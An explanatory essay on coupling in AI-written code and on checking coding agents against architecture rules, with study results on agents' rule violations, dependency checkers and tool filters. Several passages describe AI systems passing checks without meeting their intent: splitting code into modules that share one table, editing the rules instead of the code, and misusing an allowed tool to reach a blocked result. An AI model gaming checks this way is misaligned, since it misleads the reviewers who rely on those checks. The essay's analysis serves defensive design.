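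Under Enyedi's proposal, an AI system can reuse a certified module thousands of times in programs that its reviewers never imagined. The saving could be much larger than in aviation, but so could the number of unfamiliar conditions in which the module runs. If a contract stated the permitted range of every input, a computer would be able to do much of the 300 hours of checking.

### Modular in form only

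A company could set numerical limits instead of using vague words like "practicable". Suppose it tells an AI system that no module may exceed 50 lines or import more than three others, where importing a module means naming it in order to use its code. The system splits a 1,000-line payroll program it has written into 20 modules of 50 lines and gives them all access to one shared table of data.

Every module imports only the table, so a diagram of the imports shows no direct links between the 20 modules, and the program passes. But each module can change any entry in the table, so any of the 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of modules may affect each other. If one module starts storing working time in minutes instead of hours, another may print payslips with amounts 60 times too high, though neither imports the other. Five modules of 200 lines with narrow interfaces would leave only ten pairs to check,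 but the rule would reject them for being too long.

*Microskill Architecture* (2026) uses the term "Modular Mirage" for a similar pattern in AI-written code, where functions and classes sit in separate files but remain closely coupled. An AI system can produce this pattern without being deceptive. If its developers or users reward it for passing a check, it may find the easiest way to pass.

Canedo found programs like this in the task-management experiment. In 11 of 90 trials, the scan of imports found no violations, but the grading model gave the program 5 out of 10 or lower for obeying the rules. In some of these programs, a service received a reference to another service at startup, so it could call that service without importing it. In others, the component that handles web requests coordinated the services, bypassing the shared channel they were supposed to use.

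A smaller comparison is more worrying. Canedo had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the program three times without instructions about its architecture. None of these programs had a shared message channel, and their services tended to share a data store. The table compares them with three programs that the same model wrote from the prose plan.

| Average result | No architecture instructions | Prose plan |
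|---|---|---|
| Violations found by the scan | 0 | 0 |
| Automated compliance score | 96.8% | 100% |
| Grading model's score for obeying the rules | 3.0 out of 10 | 8.0 out of 10 |

The automated checks could barely distinguish programs that followed the plan from programs whose author had never seen it. The grading model isn't a reliable replacement either. It once gave full marks to a program in which the scan had found a forbidden import. A second model graded 30 of the programs and scored them 1.27 points higher on this measure.

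Measures of a whole program's structure also have loopholes. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) counts four structural problems in Java programs, such as packages that depend on each other in a circle, and divides the total by the number of lines. An AI system could halve the score of a program with 20 such problems in 100,000 lines by adding 100,000 lines without fixing any of them. The study therefore separates changes in the number of problems from changes in the amount of code.

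To close the loophole in the payroll program, the company could count every shared piece of data as a connection between the modules that use it. Under IEC 61508's guidance, engineers should control access to shared variables and justify each use. A stricter alternative is Parnas's approach, in which each kind of data belongs to one module and the others have to call that module to use it. Reviewers could also try running each module by itself with made-up inputs. They would soon find that the payslip module needs entries that 19 other modules might have changed.

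### How well agents follow written rules

Many developers now keep a file of instructions that coding agents read at the start of every session. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules from such files in 115 open-source projects. Each rule specified which parts of a program may import others. Thirty-three of the rules (18%) were already broken when they were written, and almost none of these were repaired later.

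Agents were not the main cause of the violations. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. One file has a rule against agents using a certain data library in business code, where the library already appeared 107 times. Some of these rules describe a design the team hopes to reach. An agent that reads both the rule and the code gets contradictory guidance, and a reviewer who trusts the file will think the code has boundaries that it lacks.

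Ghimire and Damian then looked at 7,480 later changes to code that the rules covered. Five of the 1,728 changes that agents had helped with (0.29%) broke a rule, compared with nine of the other 5,752 (0.16%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and they estimate that a reliable comparison would need about 54,000 changes. The low rates are encouraging, but most of the changes were to established programs, where an agent can copy the existing structure. Ghimire and Damian also report that *Mining Architectural Quality* found no change in the number of structural problems after projects adopted agents.

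Agents do worse when they have to satisfy many rules at once. In a controlled experiment, agents' programs passed a smaller share of tests when structural requirements such as fixed layers were added. Ghimire and Damian, who cite the experiment, give the average drop as 27 percentage points, while Canedo gives it as 30. A modularity requirement might therefore produce programs that are easier to read but have more faults to find, at least with the models in that experiment.

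Reviewing a program's structure after it is written may work better than describing the structure beforehand. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) compared two program architectures under four sets of instructions. The wording of the instructions changed the structure of only one architecture. An AI reviewer that considered which code belonged together changed the structure of both.

### Automatic checks and enforced isolation

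*ContextCov* (2026) turns written instructions into automatic checks. One of its examples is the code editor VS Code, whose code is organized in layers. An agent writing a general function for tidying file paths might put it in the layer for the editor's window, because the code that needs it is there. *ContextCov* builds a dependency graph and reports any dependency that crosses the layers in a forbidden direction. Other rules depend on the code's purpose, so a language model judges those and can only warn of a possible violation.

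Dependency checks are well suited to catching what Slater (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation*, calls "hallucinated coupling", where an AI system writes a correct component but imports something that the design forbids. But the checks also make mistakes. When Ghimire and Damian reviewed the 51 rules that their checker marked as broken from the start, 18 were false alarms, often because the project allowed exceptions that the checker didn't account for. Of 40 rules that it passed, five were broken. Ghimire and Damian also cite a test in which ten checkers found an average of only 77% of the dependencies.

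In one industrial study, developers had removed fewer than half of the reported violations after four months, and architects often changed the description of the design instead of the code. An AI system with permission to edit the rules could do the same in seconds. A check is much stronger if it blocks changes that break the rules and the AI system can't edit the check itself.

Isolation goes further by making the forbidden action impossible. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites an experiment on whether AI agents use software tools without permission:

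| How developers restricted the agent | Unauthorized tool calls |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 48.5–68.5% |
| Instructions with a list of permitted tools | 4.0–37.0% |
| A filter that hides all other tools | 0% |

Access to tools is easier to control than coupling between modules because developers can list the tools in advance. The figure of zero also covers only calls that pass through the filter. An agent might get the same result by misusing an allowed tool, just as Canedo's services reached each other without an import.

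The payroll company could run each module as a separate process with its own memory, if it accepts the extra running time. The modules could then no longer share a table in memory, but the AI system might move the table into a database that all 20 can edit, which would bring back the 190 possible connections. So the company would also have to let each module read or change only the data named in its contract. If the payslip module then tried to change an employee's hours, the database would block the attempt, which would show reviewers an undeclared connection.
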